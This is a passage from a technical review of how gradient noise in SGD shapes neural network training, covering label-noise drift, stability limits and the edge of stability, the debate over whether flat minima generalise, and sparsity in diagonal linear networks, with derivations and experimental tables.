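The gradient penalty closed between 72% and 85% of the difference, and the Fisher penalty closed all of it on three of the four datasets. With micro-batches of 2,560, the gradient penalty reached only 64.23% accuracy on CIFAR-100, worse than no penalty. On Tiny-ImageNet, the gradient penalty still reached 31.96% and the Fisher penalty 37.71%, so some of the benefit remained. Penalising small groups of examples worked much better than penalising something close to the full gradient, which suggests that the small-batch advantage comes from the noise part of the formula.

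The penalty may help by slowing memorisation. In *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020) found that networks which generalised poorly tended to have a large Fisher trace early in training. The Fisher trace is the average squared gradient under the network's own predicted labels. Penalising it slowed learning more on wrongly labelled examples than on correctly labelled ones.

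These experiments show that the penalty can reproduce much of the effect of small batches. They don't prove that the penalty causes this effect in ordinary SGD, because a tuned coefficient can be larger than the implicit one. Full-batch training with this kind of penalty is also central to the case that noise is unnecessary, discussed in a later section.

### Where the expansion breaks down

The derivation for SGD ignores terms of order (mη)³, so it assumes that mη, the learning rate times the number of batches in an epoch, is small. Smith and colleagues call this assumption extreme. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, an epoch had about 1,560 batches, and mη was about 24 at the best learning rate. The theory therefore cannot guarantee the close match between the best values of λ and η, and higher-order terms may also matter.

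Large steps cause a more basic problem. On a quadratic loss with curvature λ, GD multiplies w by 1 − ηλ at each step. A gradient flow can do the same only if its curvature is

−ln(1 − ηλ)/η = λ + ηλ²/2 + η²λ³/3 + …

The first two terms are the original loss and the penalty. When ηλ is above 1, the logarithm has no real value. GD then jumps across the minimum at each step, which no one-dimensional gradient flow can do. This starts at half the critical learning rate, so the expansion can fail in steep directions while training is still stable.

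The penalty is also limited because it is zero at interpolation, where every gradient gⱼ is zero. The modified loss is therefore the same for all interpolating solutions, so the penalty can only influence which one training reaches first.

### Random label errors keep the noise alive

Gradient noise can persist after a network interpolates its training data if the labels keep changing. In label-noise SGD, each step adds a fresh random error to the label of every example in the batch. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) studied the effect of this on a network that already fits the true labels.

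Suppose the network's output on example i is fᵢ, the label is yᵢ, and the loss is ½(fᵢ − yᵢ)². If the error in the label is +σ or −σ with equal probability, the gradient at an exact fit is −σ∇fᵢ or +σ∇fᵢ, which averages to zero. The Hessian H at an exact fit is the average of ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ, so the noise covariance for single examples is exactly σ²H.

The label errors push the parameters back and forth across the valley of exact fits. For a small learning rate, their variance in each direction across the valley is ησ²/(2B). Where the curvature is h, this raises the average loss by ½h × ησ²/(2B). Adding up all the directions gives

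(ησ²/4B) tr H = (ησ²/4B) × (the average of ‖∇fᵢ‖²)

Putting σ²H into the formula for the mini-batch noise penalty gives the same result. The average loss is lower where the valley is wide, so the parameters slowly drift that way, and no force along the valley floor opposes the drift. Blanc and colleagues proved that, under label noise, an exact fit is stable only if it is a local minimum of the average ‖∇fᵢ‖² among exact fits.

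Their proof covered only a short stretch of the drift. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) described the drift over about 1/η² steps, long enough for the parameters to move a substantial distance. As η approaches zero, the random parts average out and the path converges to a smooth curve that descends tr H along the set of exact fits.

*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) extended the analysis to larger learning rates. A direction with curvature h then contributes −ln(1 − ηh/2)/(2η) to the penalty instead of h/4. At nine tenths of the critical learning rate, this is about 2.6 times as large, so the penalty from large steps is strongest in the directions of highest curvature.

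### The model f = ab

The drift is easy to follow in a model whose output is the product of two parameters, a and b. With a target of 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)², which is zero everywhere on the curve ab = 1. The gradient of the output is (b, a), so the label-noise penalty is proportional to a² + b². On the branch of the curve where a and b are positive, a² + b² falls from 16.06 at (4, 0.25) to its minimum of 2 at (1, 1).

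An exact identity gives the speed. Let g be the output minus the label used in a step. The step changes a to a − ηgb and b to b − ηga, so that

new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²g²) × old (a² − b²)

In *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*, Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) use this identity to show how finite steps bring the two parameters into balance. Gradient flow would keep a² − b² constant, but finite steps shrink it, though only while g is not zero.

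Suppose the learning rate is 0.01 and the label is 0.5 or 1.5 at random, so σ = 0.5. Starting from (4, 0.25), the parameters fluctuate around the following values.

| Steps | a | b | a² + b² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 16.1 |
| 40,000 | 2.40 | 0.42 | 5.9 |
| 100,000 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 2.3 |
| 200,000 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 2.0 |

With a constant label of 1, SGD would stay at (4, 0.25). Full-batch GD on two examples with labels 0.5 and 1.5 would also stay there, because the two gradients cancel. In this model, the parameters drift along the curve only when the gradients are noisy.

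It does not improve generalisation here, however, because (4, 0.25) and (1, 1) give the same output. It can improve generalisation when a model has many such products, wᵢ = aᵢbᵢ, and can fit the data in different ways. Once each pair is balanced, aᵢ² + bᵢ² equals 2|wᵢ|, so the penalty favours weights with a small sum of absolute values and tends to set unnecessary ones to zero.

Li and colleagues proved a benefit of this kind for a closely related linear model with d inputs, only κ of which matter. Label-noise SGD can learn it from about κ ln d examples, whatever the starting point. GD with very large starting weights needs a number of examples proportional to d. With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 examples, its expected error is at least 90% of the error from always predicting zero. GD can do much better from small starting weights, so part of the benefit of label noise here is that it makes the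 starting point matter less.

### Label noise in a deep network

In 2021 Damian and colleagues tested label noise on two ResNet-18 networks that already classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly. One had been trained with full-batch gradient descent and had 76% test accuracy. The other had first memorised random labels and then learned the true ones, and its test accuracy was 48%. The team then trained both networks further with a batch size of 256 and a 20% chance of changing each label at random.

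With label-noise SGD, the first network reached the accuracy that ordinary mini-batch SGD achieved from a random start, and the second came within one percentage point of it. The trace of the Hessian fell as test accuracy rose, but this correlation doesn't show that flatness itself improves generalisation.

In the comparison run, ordinary SGD reached the same accuracy from a random start without label noise. Its advantage over full-batch GD must therefore have arisen mostly before it fitted the data, when its own noise was still strong.

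### How closely ordinary SGD resembles label-noise SGD

Before a network fits its data, the errors on individual examples act much like label errors. In the ab model, a² − b² shrinks in proportion to g², whatever the source of g. If the examples have different labels, the average of g² over single examples is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. Full-batch GD shrinks a² − b² only through the first term, while SGD shrinks it through both.

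The effect can be very small if the model fits the data quickly. With a constant label of 1 and a start at (4, 0.5), SGD with a learning rate of 0.01 reduces a² − b² by only about 0.03% before the error disappears. With label noise, the error never disappears, so SGD reduces a² − b² by about 65% in 40,000 steps.

In *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024) proved a general version of this difference for small learning rates η. Label noise moves the parameters along the set of exact fits over about 1/η² steps. Dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random, moves them over about 1/η steps. Ordinary mini-batch noise doesn't move them on either timescale, so any further regularisation at that stage has to come from another source of noise.

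Ordinary SGD would behave more like label-noise SGD on data that no model can fit exactly. Blanc and colleagues point out that adding random errors of ±σ to the labels is equivalent to running ordinary SGD on a dataset with two copies of each example, one with its label raised by σ and one with its label lowered by σ. They suggest that a similar penalty may arise whenever the data are hard enough to keep individual updates large for a long time. This might happen when a network is too small for its data or trains on contradictory labels, but not when a large image network soon reaches zero training loss.

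Even while the errors last, they need not act like label noise. Independent label errors have the same variance on every example, which makes the noise covariance proportional to the Hessian. The errors of ordinary SGD are larger on some examples than on others and change as the network learns, so the penalty they produce can differ between points in parameter space. Damian and colleagues constructed a problem in which mini-batch SGD cycles forever, which would be impossible if it were steadily descending one fixed modified loss.

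## Noise and the preference for flat minima

Ordinary SGD stops moving at an exact fit because the gradient for every training example is zero. If the parameters move slightly away, the gradients are no longer zero and can bring the parameters back or push them further away. SGD can therefore settle only in minima that are stable under its steps, and smaller batches make fewer minima stable. In trained networks, the minima that remain stable tend to be flatter. The usual argument that gradient noise helps generalisation also requires flatter minima to generalise better, which is much less certain.

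### Which minima SGD can stay in

Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, derived a condition for a model with one parameter w that fits every example exactly at w = 0. Near this minimum, the loss on example i is ½aᵢw², where aᵢ is its curvature. A step on a batch with average curvature h multiplies w by 1 − ηh. If SGD draws examples with replacement, each step therefore multiplies the expected squared distance from the minimum by

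E[(1 − ηh)²] = (1 − ηa)² + η²s²/B

where a is the mean of the curvatures and s² is their variance. The minimum is stable if this factor is at most 1. Full-batch GD has no second term, so its condition is the familiar a ≤ 2/η.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and there are two examples, with curvatures 5 and 25. Then a is 15 and s² is 100.

| Method | (1 − ηa)² | η²s²/B | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
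| Full-batch GD | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | Stays |
| SGD, batch size 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | Leaves |
| SGD, batch size 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Stays |

The theorem in the 2018 paper assumes that no example appears twice in a batch, which replaces 1/B with (N − B)/(B(N − 1)). With N = 2, as here, a batch of two would be the same as full-batch GD.

Rearranging the condition shows what noise does to the permitted sharpness:

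a + s²/(Ba) ≤ 2/η

In the example, the limit is 20. The left side is 15 for GD, 18.3 for a batch of two and 21.7 for a batch of one. Because the training examples differ, the limit allows less curvature for SGD than for GD.

SGD can leave a minimum on average even when a typical run approaches it, because a few unusual runs can dominate the average, as in the earlier example of SGD converging to a maximum. With a batch size of 1, one step on each of the two examples multiplies the distance from the minimum by 0.75 in total, so a typical run approaches the minimum. But drawing the steep example ten times in a row, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance, multiplies the distance by 58. If some noise remains at the minimum, a long enough run will eventually make an excursion like this. If the model fits the data exactly, SGD may converge first.

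SGD escapes more clearly in Wu and colleagues' own example, which has two training examples and two valleys with the same average curvature of 2. In one valley, the loss on each training example has a curvature of 2, and in the other the curvatures are 0.2 and 3.8. At a learning rate of 0.7, GD stays in either valley. In the uneven valley, taking one SGD step on each training example multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1.43 in total. SGD always left that valley, even when it started only 0.00001 from the minimum, and converged in the even one.

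With many parameters, a minimum is stable only if its sharpness is at most 2/η. Its non-uniformity, which measures how much the Hessians of single examples differ, must also be at most about √B/η when the batch is much smaller than the training set. Only the second limit depends on the batch size, so strictly the theory predicts that small batches rule out minima with high non-uniformity, whether or not they are sharp.

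In their 2018 experiments, Wu and colleagues trained small networks on 1,000 images with squared error and found that non-uniformity was roughly proportional to sharpness, so smaller batches also led to flatter minima. They then trained a network with GD at a learning rate of 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST images, 200 of which had random labels. It reached a minimum with a sharpness of 19.9 and a non-uniformity of 51.7, from which they continued training in several ways.

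| Continued training | Limit it imposes | Left the minimum? | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 71.44% |
| SGD, rate 0.1, batch of 100 | Non-uniformity 100 | No | 70.90% |
| SGD, rate 0.1, batch of 4 | Non-uniformity 20 | Yes | 72.42% |
| Full-batch GD, rate 0.3 | Sharpness 6.7 | Yes | 72.69% |
| Full-batch GD, rate 0.5 | Sharpness 4 | Yes | 72.52% |

The escapes took only a few steps, far fewer than climbing over a barrier would take. Small batches improved test accuracy by about one percentage point, but so did larger full-batch steps, which have no gradient noise.

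*The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) links SGD's stability more directly to flatness. It shows that stability under SGD limits the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues, to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, while stability under GD limits only the largest eigenvalue. Suppose a model has 100 examples, and the gradients of its outputs on them are perpendicular, each with a squared length of 10. With squared error, an SGD step on one example multiplies the error on that example by 1 − 10η, so η can be at most 0.2. The full Hessian has an eigenvalue of only 0.1 in each of the 100 gradient directions, so GD is stable up to a learning rate of 20. The trace is 10, so SGD's limit is exactly 2 divided by the trace.

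### How full-batch descent reaches the edge of stability

A stability condition rules out some minima but does not determine which of the remaining ones training will settle in. In the 2018 experiments, GD settled in minima almost as sharp as the condition allowed. At a learning rate of 0.1, the maximum sharpness was 20, and the two networks ended at 19.6 and 19.8.

In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues showed that a network's sharpness usually rises during training with GD, which they called progressive sharpening. When the sharpness reaches 2/η, it stops rising and hovers there, while the loss continues to fall, though no longer at every step. They called this regime the edge of stability.

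On a quadratic loss, any sharpness above 2/η would make GD diverge. A network's curvature changes as its parameters move, and Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee showed how this can stabilise training. Let x be the displacement from the valley floor along the direction of greatest curvature, and let y be the sharpness minus 2/η. In a simplified form of their analysis, each step changes these to

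x_new = −(1 + ηy)x

y_new = y + η(α − ½βx²)

Here α is the rate of progressive sharpening, and β measures how strongly the oscillation in x reduces the sharpness. β equals the squared length of the gradient of the sharpness, leaving out its component along x. When y is above zero, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the oscillation in x grows. Once x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness falls. It soon drops below 2/η, so the oscillation dies down and progressive sharpening resumes.

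### Batch sharpness

Under SGD, the full-batch sharpness usually stops rising before it reaches 2/η, and it stops earlier with smaller batches. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found a different quantity that does settle near 2/η. Each SGD step follows the gradient g of one batch, whose own loss has a Hessian H_B. If that loss is quadratic, the step changes it by

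−η‖g‖² + ½η² gᵀH_B g

The batch's loss therefore rises if its curvature along g is more than 2/η. Batch sharpness is the average of this curvature over batches, with more weight on batches with large gradients:

batch sharpness = E[gᵀH_B g] / E[‖g‖²]

For the two training examples with curvatures 5 and 25, batch sharpness is 24.2 at a batch size of 1, while the full-batch curvature is 15. The steeper example gets more weight in batch sharpness because its gradient is five times as large.

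Andreyev and Beneventano trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error. Batch sharpness rose and then hovered near 2/η at every batch size, and full-batch sharpness usually stayed below it. They proved that if batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by more than a small margin, the average squared batch gradient grows exponentially on a quadratic approximation of the loss.

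Noise makes SGD oscillate even on a gentle slope, so a plateau alone does not show that stability is limiting the curvature. They therefore also changed the settings mid-training. When they reduced the batch size, the loss spiked and batch sharpness then returned to about 2/η. The full-batch sharpness could not have caused the spike, because changing the batch size does not alter the full-batch loss. When they increased the batch size, progressive sharpening began again.

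The level at which full-batch sharpness settles also depends on the history of the run. When Andreyev and Beneventano lowered a network's learning rate partway through training, it ended flatter than a network trained at the lower rate from the start.

### Why noise holds the full-batch sharpness down

In *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026) added gradient noise to the equations for x and y to explain the gap between the full-batch sharpness and 2/η. Each step now also adds −ηζ to x, where ζ is the gradient noise along the direction of greatest curvature and has variance σᵤ².

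For the sharpness to stay constant on average, the average of x² must be 2α/β, exactly as without noise. But the kicks now add η²σᵤ² to the average of x² at every step. To keep it constant, the rest of the step must shrink x, which requires y to be negative. If y and x² are nearly independent, then

2α/β = (1 + ηy)² × 2α/β + η²σᵤ²

When ηy is small, (1 + ηy)² is about 1 + 2ηy, and solving for y gives a sharpness of

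2/η − ηβσᵤ²/(4α)

The last term is the sharpness gap. The valley allows a fixed amount of oscillation, so when noise causes some of it, instability can cause less. Stronger progressive sharpening (a larger α) narrows the gap because it allows a larger oscillation. Since σᵤ² is proportional to 1/B, the gap should halve when the batch size doubles, if α and β stay the same.

Liao and colleagues tested this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error and a learning rate of 0.01, for which 2/η is 200.

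| Network | Batch size | Full-batch sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 50 | 190.8 |
| Fully connected | 1,000 | 207.4 |
| Fully connected | 5,000 (GD) | 207.8 |
| Convolutional | 50 | 131 |
| Convolutional | 5,000 (GD) | 202 |

They measured the gap from the GD value, which is slightly above 200. In the fully connected network, the gap shrank in proportion to B^−1.27, a little faster than the predicted B^−1. The product βσᵤ² also followed the gap across batch sizes once they rescaled it to match the gap at a batch size of 50.

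These tests support the predicted trend but not the size of the gap. The formula depends on α, but the measured α was often negative because the theory defines it on a smooth reference path and SGD oscillates around that path. The gap of 71 in the convolutional network is also too large for the formula. It would require η²σᵤ² to be 1.4 times 2α/β, so the kicks alone would exceed the total oscillation that the valley allows. The approximation for small ηy does not hold there, since ηy is about −0.7. The gap also does not follow the temperature. With a batch size of 200, it fell from 4.3 to 2.3 when the learning rate rose from 0.005 to 0.02, presumably because α and β changed too.

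Two of Andreyev and Beneventano's results are hard to reconcile with the 2026 derivation. First, they found no consistent power law relating the gap to the batch size. Second, when they added Gaussian noise to full-batch GD, the sharpness still rose to 2/η. It settled below 2/η only when the noise came from randomly reweighting the training examples, which changes the curvature at each step as well as the gradient. The derivation uses only the variance of the gradient, so Gaussian noise with enough variance along the steepest direction should also have kept the sharpness below 2/η. Adding noise of known strength in that direction alone would test this.

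The loss function matters as well. When Liao and colleagues trained the convolutional network with cross-entropy, its sharpness peaked at about 95 and then fell to about 15, whatever the batch size. It never approached 200, so neither the edge of stability nor the gap appeared. Most classifiers use cross-entropy, so results from squared error may not apply to them.

### Momentum reverses its effect in small batches

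Momentum lets full-batch GD train in sharper regions by raising the limit on sharpness from 2/η to 2(1 + m)/η, where η is the learning rate and m is the momentum coefficient. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found the opposite effect in small batches, where batch sharpness settles near 2(1 − m)/η. For η = 0.004 and m = 0.9, that is 50, compared with 500 without momentum and 950 for momentum with very large batches. Intermediate batch sizes, including many that practitioners use on CIFAR-10, give values in between.

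For a single parameter, their analysis gives an exact limit that combines the two effects:

a/(1 + m) + s²/(Ba(1 − m)) ≤ 2/η

Momentum shrinks the term for average curvature and enlarges the term for noise. In the example with curvatures 5 and 25, m = 0.9 raises the largest stable learning rate from 0.13 to 0.25 for full-batch GD, but lowers it from 0.092 to 0.027 for SGD with a batch size of 1.

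When noise dominates, training with momentum therefore acts like training without it at a learning rate of η/(1 − m), as in the formula for temperature. With batches of four, Andreyev and colleagues found that a learning rate of 0.001 with m = 0.9 led to about the same full-batch sharpness as 0.01 without momentum, although the two networks followed different paths. They have not proved that batch sharpness determines stability with momentum, and they tested only fairly small image networks.

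### When noise favours sharper minima

All the results so far concern an upper limit on curvature. Below that limit, noise can also move the parameters along a valley of equally good fits, though not always towards flatter minima. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, studied deep linear networks whose training labels contain errors that no model can fit. They assumed that SGD minimises the penalty on squared mini-batch gradients described in the previous section, and solved for the minimum it would reach.

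If the label errors are equally large in every output, the penalty is proportional to the trace of the Hessian and SGD settles at the flattest minimum. If the errors are larger in some outputs than in others, SGD can settle at a much sharper one. Take a two-layer network that copies two independent inputs, each with a variance of 1, to two outputs. With equal errors, the formula gives a trace of 8, the lowest possible for an exact copy. With an error variance of 100 in one output and 1 in the other, it gives a trace of 18.7. The trace is higher because the weights that minimise the gradient noise dampen the noisier output, which makes the minimum sharper.

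Xu and colleagues saw the same trend in nonlinear networks, including transformers, when they made the label errors less equal in size. Sharpness stopped rising when they switched to full-batch GD, so gradient noise caused the rise. The label-noise drift in the previous section leads to flat minima because the errors in those cases are equally large everywhere.

### Why flat minima might generalise

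The early argument for flat minima was about simplicity. According to *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton and Richard Zemel, and then Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, connected flat minima with short descriptions. At a flat minimum, rounding the parameters hardly changes the loss, so specifying the network takes fewer digits. If the curvature is 100 times smaller, the rounding error in a parameter can be ten times larger for the same rise in loss, which saves about 3.3 bits per parameter. A network with a short description has less capacity to store chance details of its training set.

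Keskar and colleagues' 2016 results on large batches seemed to support this. A 2019 study by Yiding Jiang and colleagues compared more than 40 possible predictors of generalisation, and those based on sharpness did best, according to *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021). Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that lowers the loss at nearby points as well as at the current one, improved test accuracy on several tasks. Later work has made each of these findings harder to interpret.

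### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, pointed out that the same network can be at a flat or a sharp minimum depending on how its weights are written. Multiplying a rectified linear unit's incoming weights by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's output unchanged, but can make the loss surface around the weights far sharper. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) explains that such rescaling can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp.

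In the model f = ab from the previous section, with a target of 1, the sharpness at an exact fit is a² + b². It is 2 at (1, 1) and about 10,000 at (100, 0.01), but both points give the same output, so they would make the same errors on new data. Sharpness in this raw form therefore cannot by itself determine how well a network generalises.

The objection does not affect the stability results, because the learning rate applies to the weights in the parametrisation being trained. With η = 0.01, GD cannot stay at (100, 0.01), where the sharpness is 50 times the stability limit.

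The description-length argument still holds if precision is measured relative to the size of each weight. At (100, 0.01), b needs a hundred times more absolute precision than at (1, 1), but it is also a hundred times smaller, so it needs the same number of significant digits. The number of digits needed for a is also the same at both points. A measure of flatness that scales each perturbation with the size of the weight therefore gives the same value at both.

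### Correlations and counterexamples

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues tested modern networks using sharpness measures that allow for rescaling. They found that these measures correlated only weakly with generalisation, and that sharper networks sometimes generalised better. Sharpness tended to follow training settings such as the learning rate, which can help or harm generalisation depending on the task. A correlation found by varying only the learning rate or batch size may therefore reflect some other effect of that setting.

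In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) found that weight decay, data augmentation and even SAM often led to sharper minima, sometimes with better test performance. They also constructed classification problems that required a very tight boundary between the classes. Networks that learned such a boundary were sharper but still generalised perfectly. The sharpness of a network that generalises well therefore depends partly on the function it has to learn.

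Theory gives no general rule either. In 2023 Kaiyue Wen and colleagues identified three cases among two-layer networks with rectified linear units, depending on the data and the architecture:

- All the flattest networks that fit the data generalise well.
- Some of the flattest networks generalise badly, and methods that minimise sharpness find them.
- Some of the flattest networks generalise badly, but methods that minimise sharpness still find good ones.

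In the third case, flatness cannot fully explain the method's success. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) adds counterexamples in stochastic convex optimisation, the setting of the theorems on single-pass SGD. It proves that a sharpness-aware version of gradient descent can converge to a flat minimum and still do worse on new data than ordinary GD or SGD. SAM can also do worse, and may not reach a flat minimum.

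### The flattest regions can stop training

*Flatland* (Galli, Fox and colleagues, ICML 2026) studied GD with the largest steps that still let it converge. Its method doubles or halves the learning rate at each step and allows some increases in the loss. This kept full-batch GD at the edge of stability from the start of training, and the sharpness often fell to the lowest possible value.

That value is 2/K for a classifier with K classes, trained with squared error averaged over its K outputs. The last layer adds a constant, called a bias, to each output, and the curvature of the loss with respect to each bias is always 2/K. The largest eigenvalue cannot be smaller than that, so with ten classes the sharpness is at least 0.2.

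Networks that reached this minimum within the first 100 or so steps stopped learning. Their accuracy was no better than random guessing, the gradients in their hidden layers were tiny, and in at least one layer more than 95% of the units output almost zero. These points were saddles, and the loss was flat around them because most of the network had stopped responding to its inputs. When the researchers kept the learning rate below K, which at the edge of stability keeps the sharpness just above 2/K, networks that had previously failed to learn now trained successfully.

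The result shows that making the loss surface as flat as possible is a bad goal, but it provides little evidence about whether flatter minima generalise better among networks that fit the data. The failed networks had a high training loss, and Galli and colleagues warn against comparing the flatness of points with different training losses. Their experiments used only 5,000 training images, but they show that full-batch steps can reach extremely flat regions without gradient noise.

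### If flatness is only a correlate

The stability results would hold even if flatness often accompanied good generalisation without causing it. Small batches and large learning rates would still exclude some minima, and those minima might generalise worse on average for reasons other than their sharpness.

SGD noise may help generalisation by making a network fit its training examples more evenly. If small changes to the weights raise the loss much more steeply on a few examples than on the rest, the network may have memorised those examples. SGD's stability condition limits such differences. Wu and colleagues suggested that a more uniform fit to the training data also helps with new data, but their experiments cannot separate this effect from that of flatness, because non-uniformity and sharpness were nearly proportional. Noise may also favour networks that use fewer features or units,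 and these networks may tend to lie in flatter minima.

In either case, lower sharpness after small-batch training would not be evidence that the noise had helped. Researchers would have to measure the unevenness or the number of active features directly, and check whether changing it affects test accuracy when sharpness stays the same. They would also need to compare the results with full-batch training at a large learning rate, because large steps alone can produce flat minima.

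## Noise and the preference for sparse or simpler networks

Gradient noise might help a network generalise by leading it to rely on fewer inputs, features or units, whether or not it reaches a flatter minimum. Theorists have proved such a benefit for diagonal linear networks, a very simple model. Deep networks also become simpler when they train with large, noisy steps, but it is harder to show that the noise causes this. In some settings, noise makes a network worse.

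### How the starting point decides between sparse and dense fits

A diagonal linear network predicts a weighted sum of its inputs, and the weight on input i is the product of two parameters, wᵢ = aᵢbᵢ. It is the earlier model f = ab repeated once for each input. When there are more inputs than training examples, many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and the starting point affects which of them GD finds.

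Suppose the label always equals the second input, and the only training example has inputs 1 and 2, so its label is 2. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 2 fit this example. Let every a start at s and every b at zero, so that both weights start at zero. Gradient flow then gives the following fits, where the test error is the expected squared error on new examples whose inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.

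| Starting scale s | w₁ | w₂ | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.998 | 0.00003 |

When the initial weights are large, gradient flow finds the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, which uses both inputs. As the initial scale s shrinks, the fit approaches the sparse one with the smallest sum of absolute weights. Blake Woodworth and colleagues proved this for diagonal linear networks in general.

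This happens because the gradient for a is proportional to b and the gradient for b is proportional to a, so a small weight grows roughly exponentially, and faster if its input is larger. When both weights start tiny, they have to grow for a long time before they fit the example, and by then w₂ is much larger than the other. From a large start, a and b barely need to change, so the growth has no time to compound. However, training from a tiny start is slow, because it begins near a saddle, the point where every a and b is zero.

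### Noise acts like a smaller start

In the ab model, finite steps shrink a² − b², and gradient noise makes it shrink faster. The same happens for each input of a diagonal network, where a² − b² starts at s². Training therefore ends roughly where gradient flow would end if it started from a smaller s. SGD lowers this effective s more than full-batch GD at the same learning rate.

Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, turned this into a theorem about an SDE model of SGD. With high probability, the SDE converges to an exact fit. It is the fit that gradient flow would reach if the starting scale for input i were multiplied by

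exp(−2ηmᵢ ∫ L dt)

Here mᵢ is the average square of input i in the training set, and the integral adds up the training loss over the whole run. With η = 0.01, mᵢ = 1 and an integral of 100, the scale falls to 14% of its original value. When the loss falls more slowly, the noise lasts longer and the solution becomes sparser.

In their 2021 experiments, which used 40 examples and 100 inputs of which only five mattered, SGD reached a lower test error than GD at a range of starting scales. When they started GD at the reduced scale calculated from an SGD run, it reached approximately the same solution as SGD. A smaller starting scale can therefore replace noise in producing sparsity in this model, but with noise, training can reach the sparse solution without starting so close to the saddle.

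The theorem requires very small learning rates, about two millionths for a 99% success probability on a problem of this size with a starting scale of 0.1 and true weights that add up to 5. In *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026), García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues later showed that an SDE can describe SGD accurately at much larger learning rates when there are many inputs. The randomness of single steps then averages out, and the test error and the trace of the Hessian follow predictable curves, even at learning rates too large for training to converge. This result makes the SDE approach more credible, but it does not extend the theorem about sparsity, because their SGD draws a fresh example at every step, while Pesme and colleagues reuse a small training set.

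### Why uniform noise fails

Adding noise of equal strength to every parameter does not have the same effect. *Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Lee and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a random walk that has no gradient. Suppose a parameter v starts at 1 and each step multiplies it by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. In a typical run v shrinks, as in the earlier example of SGD converging to a maximum, and reaches 0.06 after 20 steps. If each step instead adds or subtracts 0.5, v wanders away, with a standard deviation of 2.2 after 20 steps. Noise proportional to v keeps v near zero because the steps shrink as v does.

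In a diagonal network, gradient noise has this multiplicative form. The gradient restores the weights needed to fit the data, while the others shrink. This requires noise proportional to each parameter separately. If its strength depended only on the overall size of the parameter vector, small parameters would receive too much noise to stay near zero.

HaoChen and colleagues proved the contrast for a close variant in which each weight is a square, v². If only r of the true weights are non-zero, label-noise SGD with a suitable learning-rate schedule can recover them from about r² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, however large the starting values are. GD from large starting values settles at a nearby dense fit. With uniform Gaussian noise and at least three times as many inputs as examples, the parameters have no stable long-run distribution, even if every true weight is zero. In that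 zero-weight case, the true solution is the flattest exact fit, but a preference for flatness alone would not be enough to find it, because so many bad fits have only slightly greater curvature that the parameters drift off among them.

In 2020 they also trained VGG-19, an image network, on CIFAR-100. Adding uniform Gaussian noise to large-batch training improved validation error by only about 2%, even at the best strength. Adding label noise improved it by about 15% and matched small-batch training. Li and colleagues found that Gaussian noise with SGD's covariance works as well as SGD, so the bell shape of the uniform noise probably doesn't explain why it helped so little.

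The theorem concerns label noise, which *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes as a kind of parameter-dependent noise that is particularly easy to analyse. Ordinary mini-batch noise may fade too soon to have the same effect.

### Large steps keep the noise alive

A large learning rate can stop the noise from fading. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022), Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues point out that an SGD step is the same as a full-batch step on labels with random errors, where the variance of the errors is proportional to the current training loss. When the steps are too large, the parameters bounce between the walls of a valley instead of settling at the bottom, and the loss stays roughly constant. The strength of the noise then stays roughly constant too, and SGD behaves much like label-noise SGD.

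The noise in this regime should reduce the gradients of the network's outputs wherever they are not needed to fit the data. A rectified linear unit would then be active on fewer training examples. Andriushchenko and colleagues could not prove this for deep networks, so they measured the share of features in a layer that were both active and distinct, counting features as one if their activations had a correlation of at least 0.95.

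One experiment used DenseNet-100, an image network, trained with a batch size of 256. On CIFAR-100, without momentum or data augmentation, small steps gave a test error of about 60%, while large steps followed by smaller ones gave about 35%. Near the output, 50–60% of features were active and distinct after training with small steps, compared with 10–20% after large ones. Test error kept falling as the period of large steps grew longer, although the training loss was not improving during that period.

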